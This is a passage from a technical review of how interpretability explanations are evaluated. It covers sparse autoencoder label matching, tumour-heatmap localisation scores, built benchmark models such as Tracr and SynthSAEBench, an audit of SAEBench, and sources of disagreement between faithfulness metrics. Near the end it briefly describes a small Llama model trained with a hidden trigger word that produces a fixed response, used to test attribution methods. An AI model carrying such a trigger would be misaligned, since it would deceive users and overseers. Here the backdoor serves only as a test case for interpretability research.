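In 2019, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and compared six such metrics. Most of the metrics correlated with one another, though the strength of the correlation depended on the dataset, and modularity did not correlate with the others. Choosing a metric therefore also means choosing a definition, and metrics that agree on one dataset may not agree on another.

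When a model has learned its units without labels, evaluators must also decide which unit stands for which concept. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) does this greedily. It pairs the unit and concept with the best prediction score, removes both, and repeats until every concept has a unit. The results go into a "purity matrix", which is unrelated to cluster purity.

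Greedy matching can miss the best overall assignment. Suppose unit 1 predicts "red" with a score of 0.90 and "round" with 0.88, while unit 2 scores 0.85 and 0.50. Greedy matching pairs unit 1 with "red", which leaves "round" with unit 2 and a score of 0.50. The opposite pairing would have scored 0.85 for "red" and 0.88 for "round". A concept can therefore look badly represented even when a unit predicts it well, because that unit was already matched to another concept.

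### Latents and annotated attributes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied label matching to sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained four types of autoencoder on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. The labels came from CUB, a collection of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object.

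The researchers treat each latent as either active or inactive on each image. They compare this pattern with an attribute's labels using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images on which the latent is active that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute on which the latent is active). They then keep the latent with the highest F1.

Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show striped wings. Latent A is active on 15 photographs, 10 of them striped. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.57. The overlap formula from *Network Dissection*, applied to whole images instead of areas, gives 10/25, or 0.40. F1 always equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap), so the two scores rank single latents identically, although F1 is higher unless both are 0 or 1.

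Because splitting can spread one concept over several latents, Klotz and colleagues also match groups of latents. They start with the latent that best fits the attribute, set aside the images it covers, and look for another latent that fits the rest. They stop when F1 no longer improves, or after three latents. If latent B is active on 8 of the 10 striped photographs that A missed and adds 2 mistakes, the pair covers 18 of the 20 striped photographs with 7 mistakes, and F1 rises to 0.80.

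The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. This rule works when the latents split an attribute into alternatives, such as striped wings on small birds and striped wings on large ones, but not in the example Klotz and colleagues give, where one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies. Detecting "striped belly" would require both latents to be active, because counting either one would also pick up striped wings and plain bellies.

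Larger dictionaries have an unfair advantage here, for much the same reason as single-image groups do. If a latent is random, with a 50% chance of being active on any given image, the chance that it marks exactly the four birds among the eight images of birds and cars is 1 in 256. The chance of at least one perfect match is 39% among 128 such latents, and a match is almost certain among 4,096. With thousands of images, a perfect match by luck is very unlikely, but the best imperfect match still improves as the dictionary grows.

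Klotz and colleagues confirmed this with untrained autoencoders, whose matching scores rose steadily as the number of latents increased from 128 to 4,096, on both datasets and both vision models. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. After this adjustment, groups of latents still scored higher than single latents throughout, but on CLIP every autoencoder scored well below a simple classifier trained directly on the vision model's output. That output therefore contains much information about these attributes that neither one latent nor three per attribute can capture.

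### Which scores noticed that a dictionary was untrained

The team then put several existing scores through the untrained-model control, with trained dictionaries, an untrained one and random activity.

| Score | What it measures | Result of the control on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | Whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another | Little difference on either dataset |
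| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well latents predict labelled attributes | Little difference on birds; told them apart on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images remain similar after encoding | Higher for the untrained dictionary than for trained ones |
| F1 matching | Agreement between latents and labels | Clearly lower for untrained and random |

The first two scores rate individual latents. Klotz and colleagues averaged them over a whole dictionary, which the scores' designers did not intend. An untrained dictionary's high CKNNA score may be correct, because a random transformation can keep similar images close together quite well. Either way, the result shows that CKNNA is not evidence that the latents are understandable.

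### Changing one attribute

A latent can match a label without detecting what the label names. For the COCO category "sports ball", Klotz and colleagues looked at the four images that most strongly activated the matched latent. All four showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The latent seems to respond to tennis scenes, which usually contain a ball.

To separate the two, the researchers made pairs of images that differ in one respect. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain belly to a striped one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After automatic and manual checks, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. When they blindly rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed, they rejected 10.7%.

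The response score is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute, minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "striped" group switches on 40 times and off 5 times, an average change of +0.35. The "plain" group switches off 30 times and on 5 times, an average change of −0.25. The score is 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because the researchers only remove things from the scenes.

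This score fell to nearly zero for untrained dictionaries and random activity. It also disagreed with label matching about which trained dictionaries were best:

- On birds with CLIP, the TopK autoencoder matched labels better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but its response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply.
- On everyday scenes with CLIP, matching improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 latents in all four types. The response improved up to about the same size, then declined in three of them.
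- The exception on the scenes was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns several nested dictionaries. Its response kept improving up to 2,048 latents, though its scores were lower overall.
- With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on birds the Matryoshka response was best at the largest sizes.

Across all the configurations on CLIP, label matching and response correlated positively for birds. For everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero with groups of latents and negative with single latents. A researcher choosing a dictionary for everyday scenes therefore could not rely on label matching alone to predict how it responds when an object disappears.

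Klotz and colleagues conclude that oversized dictionaries become less interpretable and recommend moderate ones. The limit of three latents per attribute may explain part of the decline. When they allowed up to 20 latents per attribute in one dictionary trained on birds, about half the attributes used about five or more. If an attribute is spread over ten narrow latents, an edited image may activate only one of the seven that the score leaves out, and the score will then show no response to the change. The largest dictionary in the study is also far smaller than those for language models, which can have millions of latents, so the advice about size may not apply to them.

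The edits sometimes affected the wrong latents too. Groups matched to unedited attributes still switched on or off 12% of the time in the scenes and 21% of the time in the birds. The researchers describe these rates as low, but they do mean that a single switch is weak evidence and that the average over many pairs matters.

### Heatmaps and marked regions

For heatmaps, the labels are usually regions that people have outlined, and the scores are called localisation scores. Two are common:

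- The **pointing game** checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the region. The score is the share of images where it does.
- **Relevance mass accuracy** is the attribution inside the region divided by the total attribution.

The pointing game and relevance mass accuracy can disagree. A heatmap might put 40% of its attribution on a single pixel inside a tumour and spread the rest thinly outside it. This counts as a hit in the pointing game, but the relevance mass accuracy is only 0.40. Another heatmap might spread 80% evenly over the tumour, for a relevance mass accuracy of 0.80, but count as a miss because its highest pixel is just outside.

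Both scores depend on the size of the region. A heatmap with the same value everywhere gets a relevance mass accuracy of 0.02 if the region covers 2% of the image, and 0.50 if it covers half. Results for small tumours and large animals are therefore not comparable without a baseline such as this uniform heatmap.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether better localisation brings better faithfulness. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour, which radiologists had outlined. They trained one model only to classify the tumour type. They trained a second model to do the same, but also rewarded it when its Grad-CAM heatmap moved with the image after flipping or cropping. They did not use the outlines in training either model.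 They split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra goal | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal (IROF) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both localisation scores improved. The three faithfulness scores track the model's confidence as pixels or regions are removed or restored. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were each 0.05, smaller than the typical variation of 0.06 to 0.07 between the five parts, so they could be noise. The study therefore doesn't show a clear change in faithfulness in either direction.

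The scores in the table are also hard to compare because they come from two models rather than from two explanations of one model. The second model may rely more on the tumour, in which case the shift in its heatmaps is accurate. Or it may react differently to damaged images, which would change the deletion area even if both heatmaps were equally faithful.

The results for each tumour type suggest that the model's reaction to damaged scans affects the scores. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary model's heatmaps had a deletion area of 0.07 and a region removal score of 0.91, which look excellent, but an insertion area of only 0.43. For meningiomas the pattern reversed, with an excellent insertion area of 0.96 and a poor deletion area of 0.69. One simple explanation is that the model tends to call a badly damaged scan a meningioma. Its confidence in "pituitary" would then fall sharply whatever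 the researcher removed, while its confidence in "meningioma" would stay high after almost any removal.

### Evidence that nobody labelled

The pituitary scans also show the main difficulty with scores based on labels. The ordinary model classified the tumour correctly in about 95% of these scans, but the highest point of its heatmap fell inside the tumour in only 7%. Either the heatmap misrepresents the model or the model uses something other than the tumour, and the score can't distinguish the two.

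The second possibility is realistic for this dataset. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers predicted the tumour type from information outside the tumour, including anatomy and the choice of slice. A pituitary tumour grows at the base of the brain, so a model may be able to predict the type from the level of the slice without finding the tumour. A faithful heatmap of such a model should score badly on localisation.

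Localisation scores penalise a model equally for using real signs of disease outside the outline and for using unrelated cues such as the slice level. A tumour can cause swelling or push nearby tissue aside, and a model can legitimately use these changes. The slice level may reflect how somebody assembled the dataset, and could mislead the model in another hospital.

An explanation can agree closely with the labels without describing how the classifier works. A program that outlined every tumour without consulting the classifier would score 100% on both localisation measures but explain nothing about the classifier. This matters when researchers train models or explanations to match the outlines directly. The heatmaps may move into the tumour while the model still uses the slice level, in which case the training has hidden the fault that an auditor needed to find.

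For some questions, nobody could draw a suitable outline. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2023) points out that many brain disorders can best be explained by changes in brain networks, which need not occupy one place. A compact region would be the wrong standard for a model of such a disorder.

Labels can also be too coarse, too fine or wrong. Klotz and colleagues found a group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" for which three of the four strongest images lacked the label because the birds were orange underneath. These latents apparently detect orange plumage anywhere on the bird. That concept is easy to understand, but it counts as a mistake under the list of attributes. For "striped breast", one of the four images showed the stripes but was mislabeled.

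Agreement with labels is still useful when the question is about the labelled thing itself. A doctor using a heatmap to find a tumour needs good localisation, regardless of what the heatmap shows about the model. An engineer who wants to monitor a model for a concept can use a latent with high precision and recall on new data, as long as the latent also responds when only that concept changes.

Researchers can also label the evidence they hope a model ignores. In the earlier example of a collapsed lung, they could outline the chest tube as well as the lung and measure how much of the heatmap falls on each. If most of it falls on the tube, the model may be relying on the tube to make its diagnosis. They can test this by removing the tube from the image and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

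## Tests on models whose workings are known

A radiologist's outline shows where a tumour is, but not what the model used to classify it. To test a measure of faithfulness, researchers need a model whose workings they know, and the surest way to get one is to build it. They can then use the measure to score the correct explanation and some wrong ones, and check that the correct one gets the best score. They can also test methods that produce explanations, by comparing each method's explanation with the correct one.

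### Programs inside transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of instruction. One kind changes the value at each token separately, and the compiler turns it into an MLP. The other selects tokens and averages their values, and the compiler turns it into an attention head.

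Miller and colleagues used a program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It needs one instruction of each kind. On the text "xacx", the first instruction gives each "x" a 1 and everything else a 0, which produces 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages these values up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model stores 14 numbers for each token, 12 for the input and two for the results of the instructions. A researcher therefore knows what every part does and where every intermediate value is.

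Unlike ordinary models, compiled models have weights that are mostly zero, and no two values share the same space, so a method could find the circuit just by looking for parts that do anything. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained transformers that look more like ordinary ones to carry out known programs. Of their 86 models, 85 use Tracr programs and one uses a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

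Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to a part of a new model. They then trained the model to match the program's output under interchange interventions, which swap a step's value in both the program and the model. An earlier form of this training never tested the unassigned parts, and they found that those parts often affected the output. Their stricter version also swaps the activity of unassigned parts and penalises the model if its output changes. They trained the 16 main models until they passed both tests every time on validation data.

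The known circuit still depends somewhat on the type of intervention. Under mean ablation, only the parts in the circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation some parts outside it did too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

They then tested how well five methods separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a model to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG was about as good as ACDC.

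This ranking may partly reflect how the team built the models. Training them to pass every test left very small gradients, which could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, did badly. Because the true circuit in these models is known, researchers can also use them to check whether faithfulness misranks circuits, as it did for Geng and colleagues.

### Unit tests for attributions

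Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of software at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, applied the idea to attributions. They wrote the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, and paired each with artificial data. For example:

- One network multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
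- In another, some features cancel the effect of others, much as a recent dose of a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring.
- In a third, some features raise the scores of all classes equally, so they never change the predicted probabilities.

The third network exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. The network's irrelevant features should receive little attribution, and DeepLIFT, which compares an input with a reference input, should pass this test easily. But Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that it applied a normalisation step to the class probabilities, whereas DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended applying it to the raw scores. Following their recommendation reduced the error to zero. With an ordinary model, it would have been much harder to tell whether the attribution was wrong or the model really used those features.

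The network with cancelling features shows how results can change on a trained model. Shapley value sampling, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, had an error of 0.055 on the hand-built network, compared with 0.175 for integrated gradients. On networks trained on the same data, the errors were 0.068 and 0.060, too close to separate the two methods. In the hand-built network, cancellation reduces the gradients to zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves some gradient to measure. But the trained networks had learned the formula imperfectly, so the attributions used as the correct answers may be wrong for them.

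A known formula does not always determine a single correct attribution. Lee and colleagues calculated the attributions they treated as correct by replacing input features with a reference value, usually zero. Redundant features and the choice of reference value can therefore affect these attributions, as they affect removal tests.

### A known dictionary for sparse autoencoders

Checking a sparse autoencoder's results requires a list of the patterns the model actually uses, which nobody has for a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead replaces the language model's internal activity with artificial data built from known patterns. Its standard version has 16,384 patterns, each a list of 768 numbers. For each example, the software chooses which patterns are active, scales each by a strength, adds them up and gives the autoencoder only the total.

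The researchers also set how often each pattern occurs and which ones occur together. About two-thirds of the patterns belong to hierarchies. For instance, a pattern for "dog" could be active only when "animal" is, and never with "bird". On average, 34 patterns are active at once.

Two scores measure how well an autoencoder recovers the dictionary. The first, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different true pattern and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The second matches each latent with its closest pattern and measures with F1 whether the two are active on the same examples.

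The researchers trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of patterns in the model, because the same is probably true of real dictionaries. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common patterns, so the information was available in the data.

In these tests, selecting an autoencoder by reconstruction alone would have favored one with worse latents. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to fit the part of the input not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstruction but recovered the dictionary poorly. When the researchers made the patterns overlap more, these autoencoders reconstructed the input better, but both recovery scores fell.

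### Harmless and harmful changes

Researchers can learn something about a measure even without a known answer. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) proposed MetaQuantus, a framework that checks whether a measure is stable under harmless changes and reacts to harmful ones.

Suppose a faithfulness score gives a heatmap 0.70. Adding slight noise that doesn't change the model's prediction should barely change the score. A drop to 0.69 is acceptable, but a drop to 0.40 means the score is unreliable. A harmful change, such as scrambling the model's weights, should clearly change the score. If it stays at 0.70, the score doesn't capture something important. This second check resembles the untrained-model control.

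A measure can pass both checks without being valid. A score equal to the classifier's confidence would barely change under slight noise and would change sharply when the weights were scrambled, but it would contain no information about the heatmap. MetaQuantus is therefore more useful for ruling out bad measures than for confirming good ones.

### An audit of SAEBench

In a May 2026 audit, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, combined tests of stability with tests against a known dictionary. The subject was *SAEBench*, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, which Chanin had helped to create. The audit covered automated interpretability and five other scores:

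- **Sparse probing** selects the few latents that best predict a label, such as the language of a text, and trains a simple classifier on them. The score is the classifier's accuracy. The original version uses five datasets.
- **Sae-probes** is a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets and more careful training of the classifiers.
- **RAVEL** changes latents to alter one fact in the model's answers, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as its language. Its "cause" score measures the intended change, "isolation" measures whether the other facts stay the same, and "disentangle" is the average of the two.
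- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that learned to recognise professions from biased data, in which all the doctors might be men. The researcher removes the latents most closely linked to gender. If accuracy on balanced data rises from 60% to 70%, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%, the score is 10/30, or 0.33.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a separate classifier for each of several classes and removes the latents that matter most to one of them. If that classifier loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

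#### Repeated runs

Chanin first scored a single autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. Any differences between the runs were therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 · s. With only five runs to estimate s, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78, which gives

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93s

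For TPP with 50 latents removed, s was 0.021, so the minimum reliable difference was about 0.083. The average score was 0.094. If one autoencoder had that score, another could score almost twice as much, or almost zero, and a single run of each would not show a reliable difference. Averaging several runs lowers this minimum.

Sae-probes was much steadier, with a threshold of 0.008 when it used five latents. The average automated interpretability score was also steady, but van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of individual latents were not.

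#### Changes during training

Chanin then trained two groups of autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and scored them at intervals. The first group had four autoencoders of two types with different L0 values. The second had four variants of a single type, each trained three times from different seeds.

When at least 50 latents were removed, SCR and TPP both fell during training for all four autoencoders in the first group. When the standard 10 were removed, SCR fell for two of the four, but TPP rose for all of them. Chanin's general statement that TPP gets worse with training is therefore true only for the larger removals.

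A falling score is a warning sign, but on its own it can't show whether the score is flawed or training made the autoencoder worse. The autoencoder could get worse because training optimizes for sparsity and reconstruction, and the Matching Pursuit results show that good reconstruction can accompany poor latents.

The second group was a harder test because its variants were similar. Only seven of 34 scores, counting different settings separately, clearly distinguished them from noise, and four of those seven were basic training statistics such as reconstruction error. The scores also disagreed about which autoencoders were best. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the very different autoencoders but only 0.08 for the similar ones.

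This matters because researchers usually compare small changes to a design. But noise can determine the order of autoencoders that are almost equally good, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that the scores measure unrelated things. Each comparison also ranked only four autoencoders, so both averages are rough.

#### Checking against the dictionary

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and created artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect whether pattern 1,347 is active, or whether either of two patterns is. The second kind imitates human concepts that combine several patterns, such as "the letter L", which can be uppercase or lowercase.

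The table gives each score's rank correlation with MCC. The probing tasks in the table use combinations of patterns. All the tasks draw their patterns from the 4,096 most common, which the autoencoders should have learned.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 used) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
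| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but it could not distinguish among the better autoencoders. On single patterns with 16 latents, almost all of them scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR looked reasonable with 10 latents removed, but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. TPP had no useful correlation at its standard setting of 10. It tracked MCC best at the larger settings, but TPP scores at those settings fell during training, so no setting passed both tests. TPP also correlated more strongly with MCC when the tasks used rare patterns that the autoencoders were not expected to learn.

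Chanin counted a score as successful if it tracked either MCC or F1, which is a lenient standard. Sparse probing on single patterns with 16 latents correlated at 0.49 with MCC but −0.22 with F1. The two can disagree because F1 falls when latents are active too often, while MCC depends only on their patterns. Researchers therefore have to decide what makes an autoencoder good even when the dictionary is known.

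Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the audited scores, also recommends RAVEL's disentangle score, and advises against using SCR and TPP. In another check, Chanin took a real autoencoder and shuffled the patterns among its latents, without changing when each latent was active. RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed because they use only the latents' activity, so a researcher who reported only these three would miss the damage.

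### Carrying the results over to trained models

All these constructions gain certainty by giving up some realism.

| Construction | What researchers fix in advance | Main difference from an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | The program and every weight | Mostly zero weights; no shared space |
| InterpBench | The program and which part performs each step | Very small; one task per model |
| XAI-Units, hand-built networks | The formula, the weights and the data | One simple behaviour per network |
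| SynthSAEBench | The patterns, their frequencies and how they combine | Artificial activity; no language model |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a sparse autoencoder that fails on their data is very unlikely to work on a real language model, because the data exactly follow the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument for circuits. If they are right, a failure on a built model is more informative than a success. This is a sensible default, but the way a model is built can also cause a method to fail, as the small gradients in InterpBench and the cancelled gradients in XAI-Units suggest.

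Testing on several built models can help identify such cases. When Chanin changed how often the patterns occurred or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with MCC at the standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These values are imprecise because each variation had only five trained autoencoders, but they are a reason not to rely on the 0.65 from the standard version.

Built models are more convincing as tests when they reproduce results from real ones. On both SynthSAEBench and language models, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit autoencoders show the opposite pattern. This agreement supports using the artificial data to study these types of autoencoder. It is weaker evidence for using the data to study other questions, because patterns in real models may combine in ways that nobody has thought to include in the data.

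Chanin could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL on the artificial dictionary. Pattern 1,347 has no meaning in words, so a language model cannot describe it, and the dictionary contains no facts about cities for RAVEL to change. The audit shows that these scores can be steady and can improve during training, but not that they identify the autoencoder with the more accurate dictionary.

A real language model with a planted behaviour could provide a known answer in words. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger word. On the version that responded most reliably, feature ablation scored a perfect 1.00 for placing its attribution on the trigger, while integrated gradients scored 0.04. But the training fixed only which word the model should respond to, not which internal parts detect it, so researchers can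 use this model to test attributions but not descriptions of latents.

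## Why the measures disagree

The table lists pairs of measures that researchers have applied to the same explanations. The last row comes from *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether autoencoders with high automated interpretability scores are also useful for changing what a language model writes.

| Measures | What they scored | Result | Study |
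|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC and faithfulness correlation | Attributions for scanned documents | Strong agreement | Saifullah and colleagues |
| AOPC and infidelity | Attributions for scanned documents | No correlation | Saifullah and colleagues |
| Faithfulness correlation and infidelity | Intact and shuffled explanations | Preferred the intact one in 99.8% and 34.7% of cases | Selbæk and Hammer |
| Circuit faithfulness and agreement with the model's answers | Pairs of circuits of equal size | Opposite orders for 13% to 24% of pairs under resampling | Geng and colleagues |
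| People's ratings and their success at predicting the model | Five kinds of explanation | Ratings did not predict which explanations helped | Hase and Bansal |
| Fuzzing and people's ratings | Descriptions of latents | Rank correlation of 0.69 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Simulation and fuzzing | Two types of autoencoder | A gap of 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, 0.01 on fuzzing | Van der Ben and colleagues |
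| Automated interpretability and sensitivity | Latents of a language model | Correlation of 0.24 | Tian and colleagues |
| Label matching and response to edited images | Autoencoders for CLIP | Positive correlation for birds; near zero or negative for everyday scenes | Klotz and colleagues |
| Localisation and deletion area | Heatmaps of brain tumour scans | Localisation improved; deletion got slightly worse, perhaps by chance | Akter and colleagues |
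| SCR and recovery of a known dictionary | 35 autoencoders | Rank correlation from 0.65 to −0.64, depending on the number of latents removed | Chanin |
| Automated interpretability and steering | 90 autoencoders | Rank correlation of 0.30 | Wang, Hu and colleagues |

Two measures agree most when they make nearly the same changes to the input, or when people and a language model judge similar material. Weaker agreement has several causes.

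### Sources of disagreement

Two measures may share a name but test different properties. "Importance", for example, can mean that the model uses a feature or that the feature is related to what the model predicts. Suppose a sensor records a patient's temperature plus an error from the heat of the room, and a second column records that error. A model that subtracts the error from the sensor reading gets the temperature exactly right. The model depends on the error column, even though that column is unrelated to the patient's temperature. A removal test gives an attribution a better score for ranking this column highly, while a test against features known to be related to the temperature gives it a worse score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists many popular attribution methods that give importance to such variables, and the list includes pixel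 flipping, a removal test.

Researchers can also test the same property with different comparisons. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are an example, which is why redundancy can reverse the rankings they produce. Geng and colleagues found more misranked pairs under zero ablation than under resampling for circuits from automatic discovery methods.

Noise lowers the agreement even between measures of the same property. If the errors in scores A and B are unrelated, then on average

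observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two scores with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing. When Van der Ben and colleagues drew new extracts from the same text, they found that simulation scores had a reliability of about zero. With reliability that low, a weak correlation between simulation scores and another score would not be evidence that the two measure different things.

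Automated interpretability scores can be steady for a whole autoencoder but not for its individual latents, because errors in the individual scores cancel out when averaged. Two measures may therefore agree on which autoencoder is better but disagree on which of its latents are worth studying.

Finally, a measure can lose its value once people design methods to do well on it. Fake-CAM got an excellent score by marking nearly every pixel as relevant, although the measure might have been informative for heatmaps not designed to exploit it.

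### The choices inside a faithfulness criterion

Some disagreement would remain even if researchers could measure everything perfectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains this by dividing a faithfulness criterion into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

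In this three-part form, infidelity, which compares predicted with actual drops in output, becomes:

- **Comparison:** draw a random change I and compare the input x with x′ = x − I.
- **Assessment:** compute −[s(x) − s(x′) − Φ·(x − x′)]², where s is the model's score and Φ is the attribution.
- **Combination:** take the mean over all the random changes.

The minus sign makes higher values better. The result is exactly the negative of infidelity, so it puts any two attributions in the same order as the original formula. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight criteria this way, including these:

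| Criterion | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The score changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger drops for sets with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Chosen features removed | The score falls | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the chosen features kept | The score stays high | Only one comparison |
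| AOPC | Growing sets of top-ranked features removed | The score falls | Mean |

Changing only the comparisons a test makes can reverse how it ranks two attributions. For the earlier model max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃, the attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) is right if the test removes x₁ and x₂ together but wrong if it removes either one alone. The opposite is true of the attribution (0, 0, 0.3).

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. It requires an explanation to be accurate, but nobody can check accuracy without knowing what the explanation claims. Highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that they are enough to produce it. An attribution could predict how the score will change, rank the features, or just pick out the top few. Until someone decides which claim to test, two criteria can disagree without either being mistaken.

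This account fits the criteria in the table well. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria share one concept of faithfulness because all of them check a claim against the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their framework covers only criteria of this kind, which leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and tests that intervene on the model's internal parts. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation disagrees about the concept itself, and no choice of altered inputs would settle this disagreement.

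### Reasons for denying credit

In the United States, a lender that denies credit must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but official guidance does not require a particular method for choosing them. Shanklin and colleagues examined a method proposed by Nair and other researchers at Wells Fargo.

The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every order and averages each factor's effect to get its B-Shap contribution. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

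In this legal setting, there are good reasons to choose a reference profile near the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. One example in the guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The notices are also meant to help people improve their applications, and a nearby reference shows where an applicant fell short. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

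It is harder to decide how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
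| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But if the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, correcting that mistake would help more than correcting either listed factor, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check the credit use figure.

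Ranking factors by their individual effects can also fail. If the model instead added 4 whenever at least one of the two interacting factors was bad, and both were bad, correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so each would have an individual effect of zero.

Dividing a joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but showing what a single correction could achieve is better suited to helping applicants find errors. The rules do not specify which consideration should decide the order of the reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. They also leave the choice of assessment and combination for future work.

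### Disagreement as measurement error

Other researchers have looked for faults in the measurement. Chan and colleagues, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, compared metrics by how often they scored faithful explanations above random ones. If faithfulness is a single quantity and the existing scores measure it imperfectly, more accurate ones should agree more. Researchers can reduce faults such as unrealistic inputs, software errors and too few random draws.

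But better measurement cannot remove the disagreement in the max example, where every output is known exactly. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight metrics to uncertainty attributions, which give how much each input feature contributed to a model's uncertainty. Most of the metrics ranked the attribution methods consistently from one sample to the next, yet agreement between metrics was low. Noise alone would not produce this pattern either. Agreement was low partly because the metrics, by design, covered several properties, including faithfulness, stability and compactness.

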